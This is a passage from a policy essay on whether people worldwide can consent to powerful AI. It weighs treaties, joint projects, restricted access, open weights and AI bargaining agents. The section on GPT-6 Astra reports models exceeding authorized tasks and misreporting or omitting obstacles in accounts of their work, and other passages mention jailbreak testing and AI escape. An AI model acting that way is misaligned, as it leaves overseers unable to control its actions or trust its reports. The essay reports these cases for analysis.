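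Striking data centres in a state that has not signed the treaty is hard to reconcile with consent, because the treaty cannot take away that state's rights. The draft appeals to self-defence, but international lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack is imminent. Scher and colleagues could reply that a country building superintelligence would itself impose a danger on everyone else, which is a good reply if the danger is as great as they believe. People living near a bombed data centre would still suffer for their government's decision.

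Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the ban until scientists agree on how to align superintelligence and have shown years of success with similar problems. They also want strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored development project. They leave out the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires, so the two governments could lift the ban without asking their own citizens or those of other countries.

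### A project with shareholders

Other proposals would have several countries build AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses as its model the organization that set up the first global communications satellite system. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. Countries had votes in proportion to their use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to get the support of some allies. A new agreement in 1973 capped its share at 40%.

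Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, adapts this model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have about 9% of the world's population. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a system or what goals to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

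Any four founders could block a major decision. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, with about 90 million people between them, could block one, while India, with more than 1.4 billion, could not. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Malawi would get roughly 0.04%, far below the 1% investment it would need for a seat on the board.

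Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks a fairer plan may not be feasible. Its plan puts some limits on American power. Each founder would hold part of the model's encrypted parameters and have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres. This would be a serious obstacle for an American president who wanted to use the AI against the other founders.

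The founders would vote on how to build AGI, but by joining the project they would already have committed to building it, and eventually to building superintelligence. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this could bring AGI sooner, because it would also give the developers a lead that would let them slow down at dangerous moments. People outside the project would have to trust the developers to slow down.

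Intelsat is a weaker precedent for consent than for cooperation. A country that disliked it could refuse to build a ground station, and Forethought notes that the need for these stations made some negotiation inevitable. Releasing a superintelligence requires no similar facility in a country like Malawi, so Malawi could not refuse in the same way. Renegotiation might also fail. The draft treaty promises a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first, but by then the United States might no longer need its partners.

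### The United Nations

The UN gives poorer countries a larger role. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write annual reports on risks, opportunities and trends, which governments can discuss at the dialogue. Jimena Viveros served on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel and the dialogue. In Carnegie Council's discussion *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), she says she hopes they will lead to a binding treaty.

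The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, over American opposition. It scheduled the first two meetings of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can stop a developer from training a model, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel also has too few members to include someone from each of the UN's 193 member states.

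The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same say as India. The Assembly can pass a non-binding resolution against superintelligence. It could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on states' duties regarding AI, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court answered in 2025 that states have binding duties to protect the climate. A similar opinion on AI would not bind anyone by itself, but lawyers could cite it in other cases.

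| Route | Who decides | Who can block a decision | What happens to a country that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ban | The United States and China | Either of them | It loses access to AI chips, and risks attack if it pursues superintelligence |
| Joint project | Nine founders, led by the United States | The United States, or any four founders on major decisions | It loses AI-related trade if it keeps training frontier models |
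| General Assembly | 193 states with one vote each | No single state | Nothing, because resolutions do not bind it |

The General Assembly has the widest membership but the least power. A treaty negotiated through the UN could bind states, but only those that ratified it. Taiwan shows how much the choice of members matters. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is not a UN member and has no seat on the draft ban's council. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

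### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

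On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

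The United States and China remained far apart on wider rules. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and officials had yet to settle how the warning channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two countries were also still arguing about AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

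A warning channel could benefit people everywhere by preventing an accidental war. But none of these measures would limit how capable AI becomes or give a third country a say. The draft ban would require both governments to accept far more, including foreign inspectors in their data centres.

### Beneficiaries and deciders

People in poorer countries often appear in arguments for powerful AI because they have the most to gain from cheap medicine and faster growth. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He objects that people suffering from disease, poverty and authoritarianism in the developing world feature prominently as beneficiaries but have no part in deciding what future the essays describe.

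Two essays are a small sample, and chief executives aren't expected to consult the public before writing one. A malaria treatment might make the risk fair to the farmer, but neither company has asked her whether she would accept that exchange.

Governments can treat poorer countries the same way. Forethought recounts that when the United States planned Intelsat, it negotiated first with a small group of richer countries and expected developing nations to accept its terms easily. At the Carnegie Council, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that countries will choose which parts of AI to build and which to buy, but that some may not have that choice.

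### Governments that do not speak for their people

Even if every government agreed to the development of powerful AI, many people might not have consented. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. If a dictator accepts a 2% risk of extinction in return for AI that helps him watch his opponents, we can infer little about what his citizens want. Democratic governments can also fail to represent people, as the United States did when it tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered.

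One alternative is to choose people by lot from the whole world. Organizers did this in 2021 for a Global Assembly of 100 people on climate change. A similar assembly on AI would have about four American and seventeen Chinese members. It would represent the world's population better than the General Assembly does, though a dictator could still punish members who contradicted him. It would also have no power unless governments gave it some.

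An autocrat who vetoes superintelligence because he fears losing power still spares his people the risk. An autocrat's approval deserves more suspicion, because it exposes his people to that risk without showing that they accept it.

### A veto for every state

If every state had to agree, a single refusal would stop a project. If each of the 193 UN members independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be only about 14%. Some would probably withhold agreement to get money or favours, much as a single resident could with the power station.

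The effect of giving every state a veto depends on whether building superintelligence or banning it requires unanimous approval. Any state could prevent superintelligence in the first case and keep the race going in the second. The world is now much closer to the second case, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. Critics who say that a universal veto would stop everything usually have the first case in mind, but a veto in the second case stops people from protecting themselves.

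A large majority could decide instead. If that majority had to include most states and most of the world's people, neither a group of tiny countries nor India and China alone could impose a decision.

### Waiting while someone else builds

Supporters of American AI companies often argue that it is too risky for the United States to wait for the world's permission. If it waited, China might build superintelligence first, and people in Malawi would then live with a technology controlled by a government that its own citizens can't vote out.

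This is a good objection to one country pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint American and Chinese pause might gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. But the objection doesn't apply to an agreement that stops both countries, provided each can check that the other is complying. The farmer would also still have no vote if the United States won the race.

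Fear of a rival can also be mistaken. Ray points out that Americans supported the Manhattan Project because they believed Nazi Germany was close to an atomic bomb, which it was not. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. If both governments accept it, they will race even if each would rather stop.

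## The case for restricting access to powerful AI

Some people think developers could protect the farmer in Malawi even if she never gets a vote on superintelligence. They argue that AI affects people through what its users do with it, so developers can limit whom a system affects by limiting who can use it and for what. On this view, a hospital patient doesn't need to consent to an AI system that can break into hospital computers, as long as nobody who would attack her hospital can use it.

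### Four ways to restrict AI

Developers could limit themselves to narrow tools. Anthony Aguirre's Keep The Future Human proposes banning AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but allowing systems that lack at least one of these. A program that only reads X-rays will not take over the world, but it could still put radiologists out of work. A program that only designs viruses is also narrow, and it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

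Developers could also confine their work to secure sites, on computers with no internet connection. This makes it harder for thieves to copy a system and for the system to escape, as some test systems already have. But a system is useless unless its output leaves the site, and that output can still affect people who did not consent. An army, for example, could run a system from a sealed bunker.

A developer can also release a system to vetted users first, so that a few hundred organizations can use it instead of hundreds of millions of people. Or it can let everyone use the system but withhold dangerous functions, for example by blocking requests for hacking tools.

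Suppose each measure worked as intended. This is roughly how far it would protect someone who never used the system:

| Measure | Accident or attack | Work and prices | Political and military power | Culture and information | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools only | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | From an AI takeover, but not from every engineered virus |
| Secure sites | From theft and escape | Until results leave the site | No | Until results leave the site | From theft and escape |
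| Vetted users first | Mostly | Until wider release | No | Until wider release | From misuse by outsiders |
| Dangerous functions withheld | Mostly | No | Slightly | No | From misuse by the public |

Restricting access to powerful AI protects people best against criminals. It does little for people whose government gives way to a better-armed neighbour in a border dispute, because the neighbour would probably be a vetted user or own the secure site. It also does little for a translator who has to halve her fees to compete with a translation program, because such a program is a narrow tool that even Aguirre's ban would allow.

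### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access for defensive security work. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in free use.

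Everyone else was supposed to benefit from safer software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. But a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

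On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later it said its safeguards were now robust enough, and released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners. When separate AI systems detected a risky request to Fable 5, they passed it to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it tries to make them slow and expensive.

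The public lost some useful functions as well as dangerous ones. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a student with a harmless question about proteins would usually get a worse answer. In other fields the loss can be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, reports that the public version of its latest model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and the restricted version scored 75.3%.

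### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions and planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not to create exploits (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*).

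OpenAI already had a system for checking who its users were, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could apply for whole teams, and researchers who wanted the fewest restrictions could apply for an invitation-only level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Identity checks make criminals easier to trace, but they can't predict whether an honest employee will misuse the model after losing her job.

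OpenAI promised that Astra would refuse dangerous requests from people outside the programme. In tests with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a criminal who tried twenty times would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice his chances are probably lower, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and tightens the limits on accounts it considers risky. A single answer may also be too little for an attack.

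OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Shelving it protected the public from whatever the model might have done in their email and files, but OpenAI still had the model.

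About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it had stricter cyber limits and was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. But it more often failed to mention obstacles when reporting on its work, and it resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. OpenAI adjusted the limits before release and said it was investigating the omissions. The shelving of GPT-6.1 shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety. It also shows how much depends on the standard the company sets, since outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met the one that GPT-6.1 failed.

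### Mosquitoes that cross borders

Biologists have faced a similar problem with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through wild populations. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose each pair of mosquitoes has two surviving young, and carriers always mate with non-carriers. After ten generations, a carrier of an ordinary gene would have an average of one descendant carrying it, while a carrier of a drive that all offspring inherit would have 1,024.

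A gene drive against malaria could save many lives, but mosquitoes cross borders. In 2018 Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues published models in which releasing a few carriers of a standard drive was often enough for it to spread into neighbouring populations. A village that agreed to a release could therefore be deciding for the whole region.

Esvelt and others have proposed gene drives that limit themselves. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which makes the next one spread. Nothing makes the first part spread, so it gradually disappears, then the second stops spreading, and eventually the whole drive stops. Another kind spreads only when carriers make up a large enough share of the local population, so it dies out if only a few stray into the next village. If either kind worked in the wild as it does in the models, one community could accept a drive without imposing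 it on its neighbours. So far these are mostly designs and laboratory work.

Scientists have also tried to get the agreement of whole communities. Esvelt went to Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two American islands where Lyme disease is common, and proposed releasing mice with inherited immunity so that fewer ticks would pick up the infection. His team had not yet engineered any animals for the islands, so residents could influence the design as well as reject it. This addresses Hansson's complaint that people usually get to consent only to a finished proposal. The team decided not to use a gene drive there.

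In Burkina Faso, the research consortium Target Malaria spent years talking to villagers before it released several thousand genetically modified male mosquitoes in the village of Bana in July 2019. The males were sterile and had no gene drive, so the change could not spread. The project asked the community to agree to the release, and asked individuals to consent to activities such as collecting mosquitoes in their homes. Critics, including the campaign group ETC, said many local people were poorly informed. Even after this careful process, a villager who objected could not keep the mosquitoes out of her yard, which left her in the same position as an outvoted resident of the power station town.

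In August 2025, shortly after the project released another batch of modified mosquitoes, Burkina Faso's military government stopped the work and told the team to destroy its samples. Whether or not this was wise, it was still possible because the project had never released mosquitoes with a gene drive in the country.

### What self-limiting AI would look like

An AI system with open weights resembles a standard gene drive, because anyone with a copy can make more and the developer can't recall them. A system that runs only on the developer's computers is more like the sterile mosquitoes. Suppose a town agreed to use such a system in its school and clinic for two years, and the developer accepted requests only from those two buildings. If the residents disliked it, they could let the licence lapse.

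The system's abilities could still spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The developer can then copy some of the existing model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic tries to detect large-scale distillation of Fable 5 and sends those requests to its weaker model too.

AI's effects can also spread beyond the place where the system is used. If the town's translators used their licence to sell cheap translations worldwide, a translator abroad would still have to halve her fees. To be a real equivalent of the self-limiting gene drive, a restriction would have to limit where the AI's results go as well as where it runs. This seems feasible for an AI that tutors schoolchildren or reads X-rays, but much harder for one that writes software, makes scientific discoveries or draws up military plans. Such a restriction would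 also be little use against a superintelligence able to escape from the developer's computers.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model protects people only until somebody outside the restrictions has an equally dangerous one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate is for general ability, and the gap may be larger or smaller for hacking. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards.

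Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Hackers are drawn to open models because they can run them on their own computers and change their settings, so the developer can't cut them off by closing an account.

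Spies could also steal a restricted model. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, defines five levels of security. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below the third, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. Security at that level may stop ordinary criminals but probably not a determined state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, says better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, which could slow the companies down. OpenAI recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

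Supporters of restricted access reply that they never expected to keep these abilities secret forever, and that a delay of a few months can be very valuable. To fix 10,000 flaws in four months, software makers would have to fix about 83 a day. At a hypothetical rate of 50 a day, 4,000 would remain when an open model caught up, which is much better than 10,000. Because new software brings new flaws, software makers would need a head start each time a more capable model appeared.

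There is some evidence that the fixes help people outside the programmes. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for routers, the devices that connect homes and offices to the internet. The manufacturer, MikroTik, released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already seen, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Anyone with one of these routers can install the fixes, even if they have never used AI. OpenAI has an interest in publicising such cases, but outsiders can check the published fixes.

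A head start helps much less against an engineered virus than against a software flaw, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone. For the translator, a four-month delay postpones the drop in her rates by four months.

How fast dangerous abilities spread also depends on what other developers do. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have recently released models with weaker hacking abilities. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If these limits last, open models could fall further behind in hacking ability even while they keep up in other ways. But nobody can recall the copies that hackers already have, and a single developer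 who refuses to cooperate could undo the restrictions.

### Permitted uses

Restrictions on dangerous requests leave most uses of AI alone. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, which are the sessions most likely to change work and prices, customers got essentially the full power of the model. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a huge body of code in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. A programmer elsewhere could lose that sort of work without ever using the model, and safeguards against dangerous requests would not prevent it.

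Keep The Future Human argues that safeguards may stop a chatbot from helping to build a bomb, but can't prevent job losses or the concentration of power, because these come from permitted uses that make money for the developers. Vetting has a similar limit. If an insurance company passed every security check and used a restricted model to decide which claims to refuse, the people whose claims it refused would be affected even though they had no access to the model.

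Defenders have a good reply for some of these effects, because restricted AI can produce things people are free to refuse. Using only protein-design tools, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins that might become drugs, and nine of the 14 targets in Anthropic's study yielded strong candidates. If one became a medicine, patients could refuse it. The insurance customer has no similar protection unless a law gives her a right of appeal.

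Supporters of restricted access can also say that it was meant only to confine serious dangers, and that governments can deal with lost income through taxes and employment law. This is reasonable, but it gives up the broader claim that limiting use limits whom AI affects. A developer could reduce these wider effects by licensing a model only for listed purposes, such as finding software flaws. It would then have to check how thousands of customers used the model's answers, and turn down most of the people willing to pay.

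### Who keeps access

Restrictions usually leave the full system with the people who impose them. When OpenAI blocks the public version of Astra from writing exploits, it keeps access to that ability and decides who else may have it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, says that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse the power of AGI at the expense of the common good, and that the institutions to prevent this don't exist yet. Restricting access could make the problem worse, because a bank or an army with the best AI gains most when others can't have it.

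The companies also have a financial interest in choosing who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. A company that warns about dangerous AI and sells protection from it isn't necessarily exaggerating the danger, but it has a reason to favour high-paying customers over, for example, a small hospital in Malawi.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company shut off the models for everyone to make sure it complied. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair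 process set out in law. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. It said it did not think this should become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Two months later companies were still unsure how the government's list of trusted partners worked (The Information, *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*). An elected government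 has a better claim to make these decisions than a company does. But voters have little to judge if the list is secret or confusing, and people in other countries have no say at all.

Defenders reply that access is widening and that outsiders can watch the companies. Anthropic's partners now come from many countries, and OpenAI has given its cyber models to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to Ukraine's digital ministry. OpenAI has also promised four independent organizations "deep access" to its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will look at whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions. That test is useful, but it would not catch a model that faithfully carried out a developer's plan to take power.

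Defenders of restricted access can also point out that wider access would harm people. If OpenAI gave everyone Astra's full abilities in order to be fair, criminals could use them to attack hospitals, and patients would suffer. This is a strong argument for keeping hacking tools from the public, at least until software makers have fixed the worst flaws, but a much weaker one for letting a company or a president decide alone who gets them. A court or an independent agency could review the list of approved users, publish the criteria and hear appeals from people left off it, without giving criminals access.

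Aguirre's proposed ban comes closest to avoiding the problem because it also applies to developers and governments, so nobody would keep a full version while the public got a limited one. But whoever enforced the ban on every country and company would also need a good deal of power.

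## The case for spreading control over AI widely

Some people think AI imposes on others mainly because few people control it. Most people lack the means to choose an AI system for themselves, refuse one, or respond when someone else's system harms them. Proponents of this view want to give those means to as many people as possible. A clinic could run its own medical AI, a resident could charge a company for the noise it makes, and a pensioner could insist on dealing with a human clerk.

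### Open weights

Most people use advanced AI on the developer's computers. The developer can read what they type, decide which questions the system answers and close their accounts. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it in private and change it. A clinic in Malawi could adapt the model to the local language, keep patients' records in the building and keep using the model even if the developer went bankrupt. The clinic would also keep its access under a government order like the one that led Anthropic to shut off its newest models, because nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

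Supporters also value outside scrutiny and competition. Researchers can study published weights without the developer's permission, and many companies can build rival products on one model. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that wider access to models trained on public data could narrow the gap between countries.

Open weights do much more to help people use AI than to help them refuse it. The translator could run a free translation model, but so could the agencies, and her fees would still fall. The largest open models also need computers that a small clinic can't afford, so practical control often passes to whoever owns the hardware.

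The permanence of published models benefits criminals as well as the clinic. A developer that finds a danger in a model it has published can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to spread protection as well as power. In *d/acc* (short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), he calls for faster progress on technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority.

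He illustrates it with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filters clean the air in most buildings, and pocket devices beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when they hear the beep and stay at home if they test positive. The disease dies out within two months without anyone ordering a lockdown.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice, and this cuts the infections they pass on by 60%, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96. Since that is below one, the outbreak shrinks. This also protects the 40% who ignored the advice and people who have never used AI.

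Buterin disagrees with people who want to decentralize AI but neglect defence. He thinks a society where attack is easy risks either a catastrophe or a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power. He also rejects central control in the name of safety, because the danger often comes from the centre. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws.

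The criticism he takes most seriously is that all this could take decades, while AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He offers two stopgaps. The first is to make people legally liable for harm done by AI, mainly those who use it but also the companies that build or supply it. He would even consider making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would give a water company, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers against rogue AI.

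If liability were not enough, he would support a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could easily exempt its own army.

This plan is meant to spread control, but it centralizes a lot of power. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign, and a hospital that relied on that AI would have no say. Buterin could reply that none of them could gain an advantage by doing so, because it would stop everyone at once. He accepts that both measures are temporary, since he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

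### Agents that bargain

Air filters don't protect neighbours from a data centre's noise. Economists call such a side effect on outsiders an externality. Ronald Coase argued that people could settle externalities by private agreement if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because somebody has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the agreement.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI could remove most of these costs. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In his proposal, everyone has an AI agent that learns what they care about and negotiates for them. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's agent could ask passing diesel trucks for a higher fee, and a truck's agent could pay it or choose another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately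 form a coalition and name a price.

Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $10 million but cost each of 5,000 residents $1,000 in noise and disturbance. If the residents have a legal right to stop it, the owner has to pay them and also cover the cost of reaching the agreements.

| Cost of reaching each agreement | Compensation | Cost of all agreements | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
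| $1,500 | $5 million | $7.5 million | $12.5 million | No deal |
| $1,000 | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million | The owner breaks even |
| $50 | $5 million | $0.25 million | $5.25 million | A deal, with $4.75 million left over |

If each agreement costs $1,500, the agreements cost more than the noise does, so a project that could have benefited everyone fails. If each costs $50, the owner can compensate all the residents and still have $4.75 million to keep or share with them. This is an improvement on the power station case, where the company could only give up or build over somebody's objection.

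Others also expect bargaining costs to fall. The economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity* predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically, though the results will depend on how capable the agents are. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme at ARIA, a British public research agency, on agents that negotiate and check agreements for the people they represent.

It is less clear whether a deal between agents amounts to the residents' own consent. People can authorize someone to act for them, as they do when they hire a lawyer, and few would want to approve each passing truck. But if the deal is for a data centre that will hum for ten years, a resident should probably hear the terms herself. Two hours of her time at $25 an hour would raise the cost of each agreement to $100 and the total to $5.5 million, which need not ruin the deal. However, a resident who wanted nothing to do with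 AI would need an AI agent to collect her money, or a human agent at roughly the old price.

### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Bargaining can't begin until somebody decides who holds the right. If the data centre's owner had a right to make noise, the residents would have to pay the owner at least $10 million to stop, and quiet is worth only $5 million to them. The data centre would go ahead as before, but the residents would get nothing.

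Now suppose the noise cost each resident $3,000, or $15 million in total. Residents with a right to quiet would keep it, because the owner couldn't pay them enough to give it up. Without that right, each would have to pay at least $2,000 to stop the project. If they couldn't afford that, they would have to live with a data centre that did more harm than good.

Krier accepts that the starting point matters. He notes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. Krier would begin with existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics, so bargaining would still depend on collective authorization. Bargaining would also do little for the translator, because she has no legal right to her current fees and her agent would have nothing to sell.

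Making bargaining easier doesn't get rid of holdouts either. If the owner has promised the other 4,999 residents only enough to compensate them for the noise, the last one to sign can demand nearly all of the remaining $4.75 million. If two people demand that much, the deal fails. Others may refuse at any price. If one person in a thousand would do so, the chance that none of the 5,000 residents would refuse is about 0.7%.

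Krier's solution is for residents to pool their agents. Each person privately states the least she would accept, the software makes the owner one offer for the whole group, and everyone receives the same price if the owner accepts. Asking for too much could then make the deal fail. But suppose 4,999 residents would accept $1,000 and one, whose baby wakes at every sound, truly would not accept less than $3,000. Paying everyone $3,000 would cost $15 million, so the owner would refuse. Paying everyone $1,500 would let the deal go through, but the group would have overruled her.

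He would also penalize people who keep naming extreme prices, for example by taxing them on the value they claim. At 1% a year, a resident who valued her quiet at $100,000 would pay $1,000 a year to keep refusing. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would also punish people who honestly named a high price, unless they were rich, and having to pay it every year would weaken their power to refuse.

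A reader objected on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, that rich people would have better agents and could outwit everyone else. Krier suggests that governments could pay for basic agents, much as they pay for public defenders, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a negotiating agent's success, unlike a phone's, depends on how good the other side's is. A data centre owner with a better agent might learn that residents would settle for $1,000 and offer them $1,001. The residents would be no worse off than without the data centre but would get almost none of the gain. If a weak agent underestimated the noise and accepted $600, its client would lose $400.

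Krier concedes that some risks can't be priced. A terrorist who plans to release a pathogen won't negotiate with his victims' agents, and no payment could bring the victims back. Krier leaves this danger to the state, which would also enforce contracts and forbid agents from making catastrophic deals. Bargaining could therefore settle many disputes about noise, traffic and smoke, but it can't justify exposing the farmer in Malawi to a superintelligence.

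### Boundaries

Bargaining agents have to work out what people want, and they can easily get it wrong. In his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch looks for something easier to observe. He thinks game theory has missed the importance of boundaries between living systems, such as a person's skin, the walls of a home or a country's border. Applied to AI, this means a system should leave alone what lies inside people's boundaries unless they let it in.

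On this account, a person's boundary has channels through which she and the world affect each other. An advertisement reaches her through her eyes, and she can look away. A program that secretly reads her diary to find out what frightens her takes information from inside the boundary without her choosing to share it. An observer could in principle detect this by measuring how much the program's behaviour reveals about her private life, without first working out her preferences.

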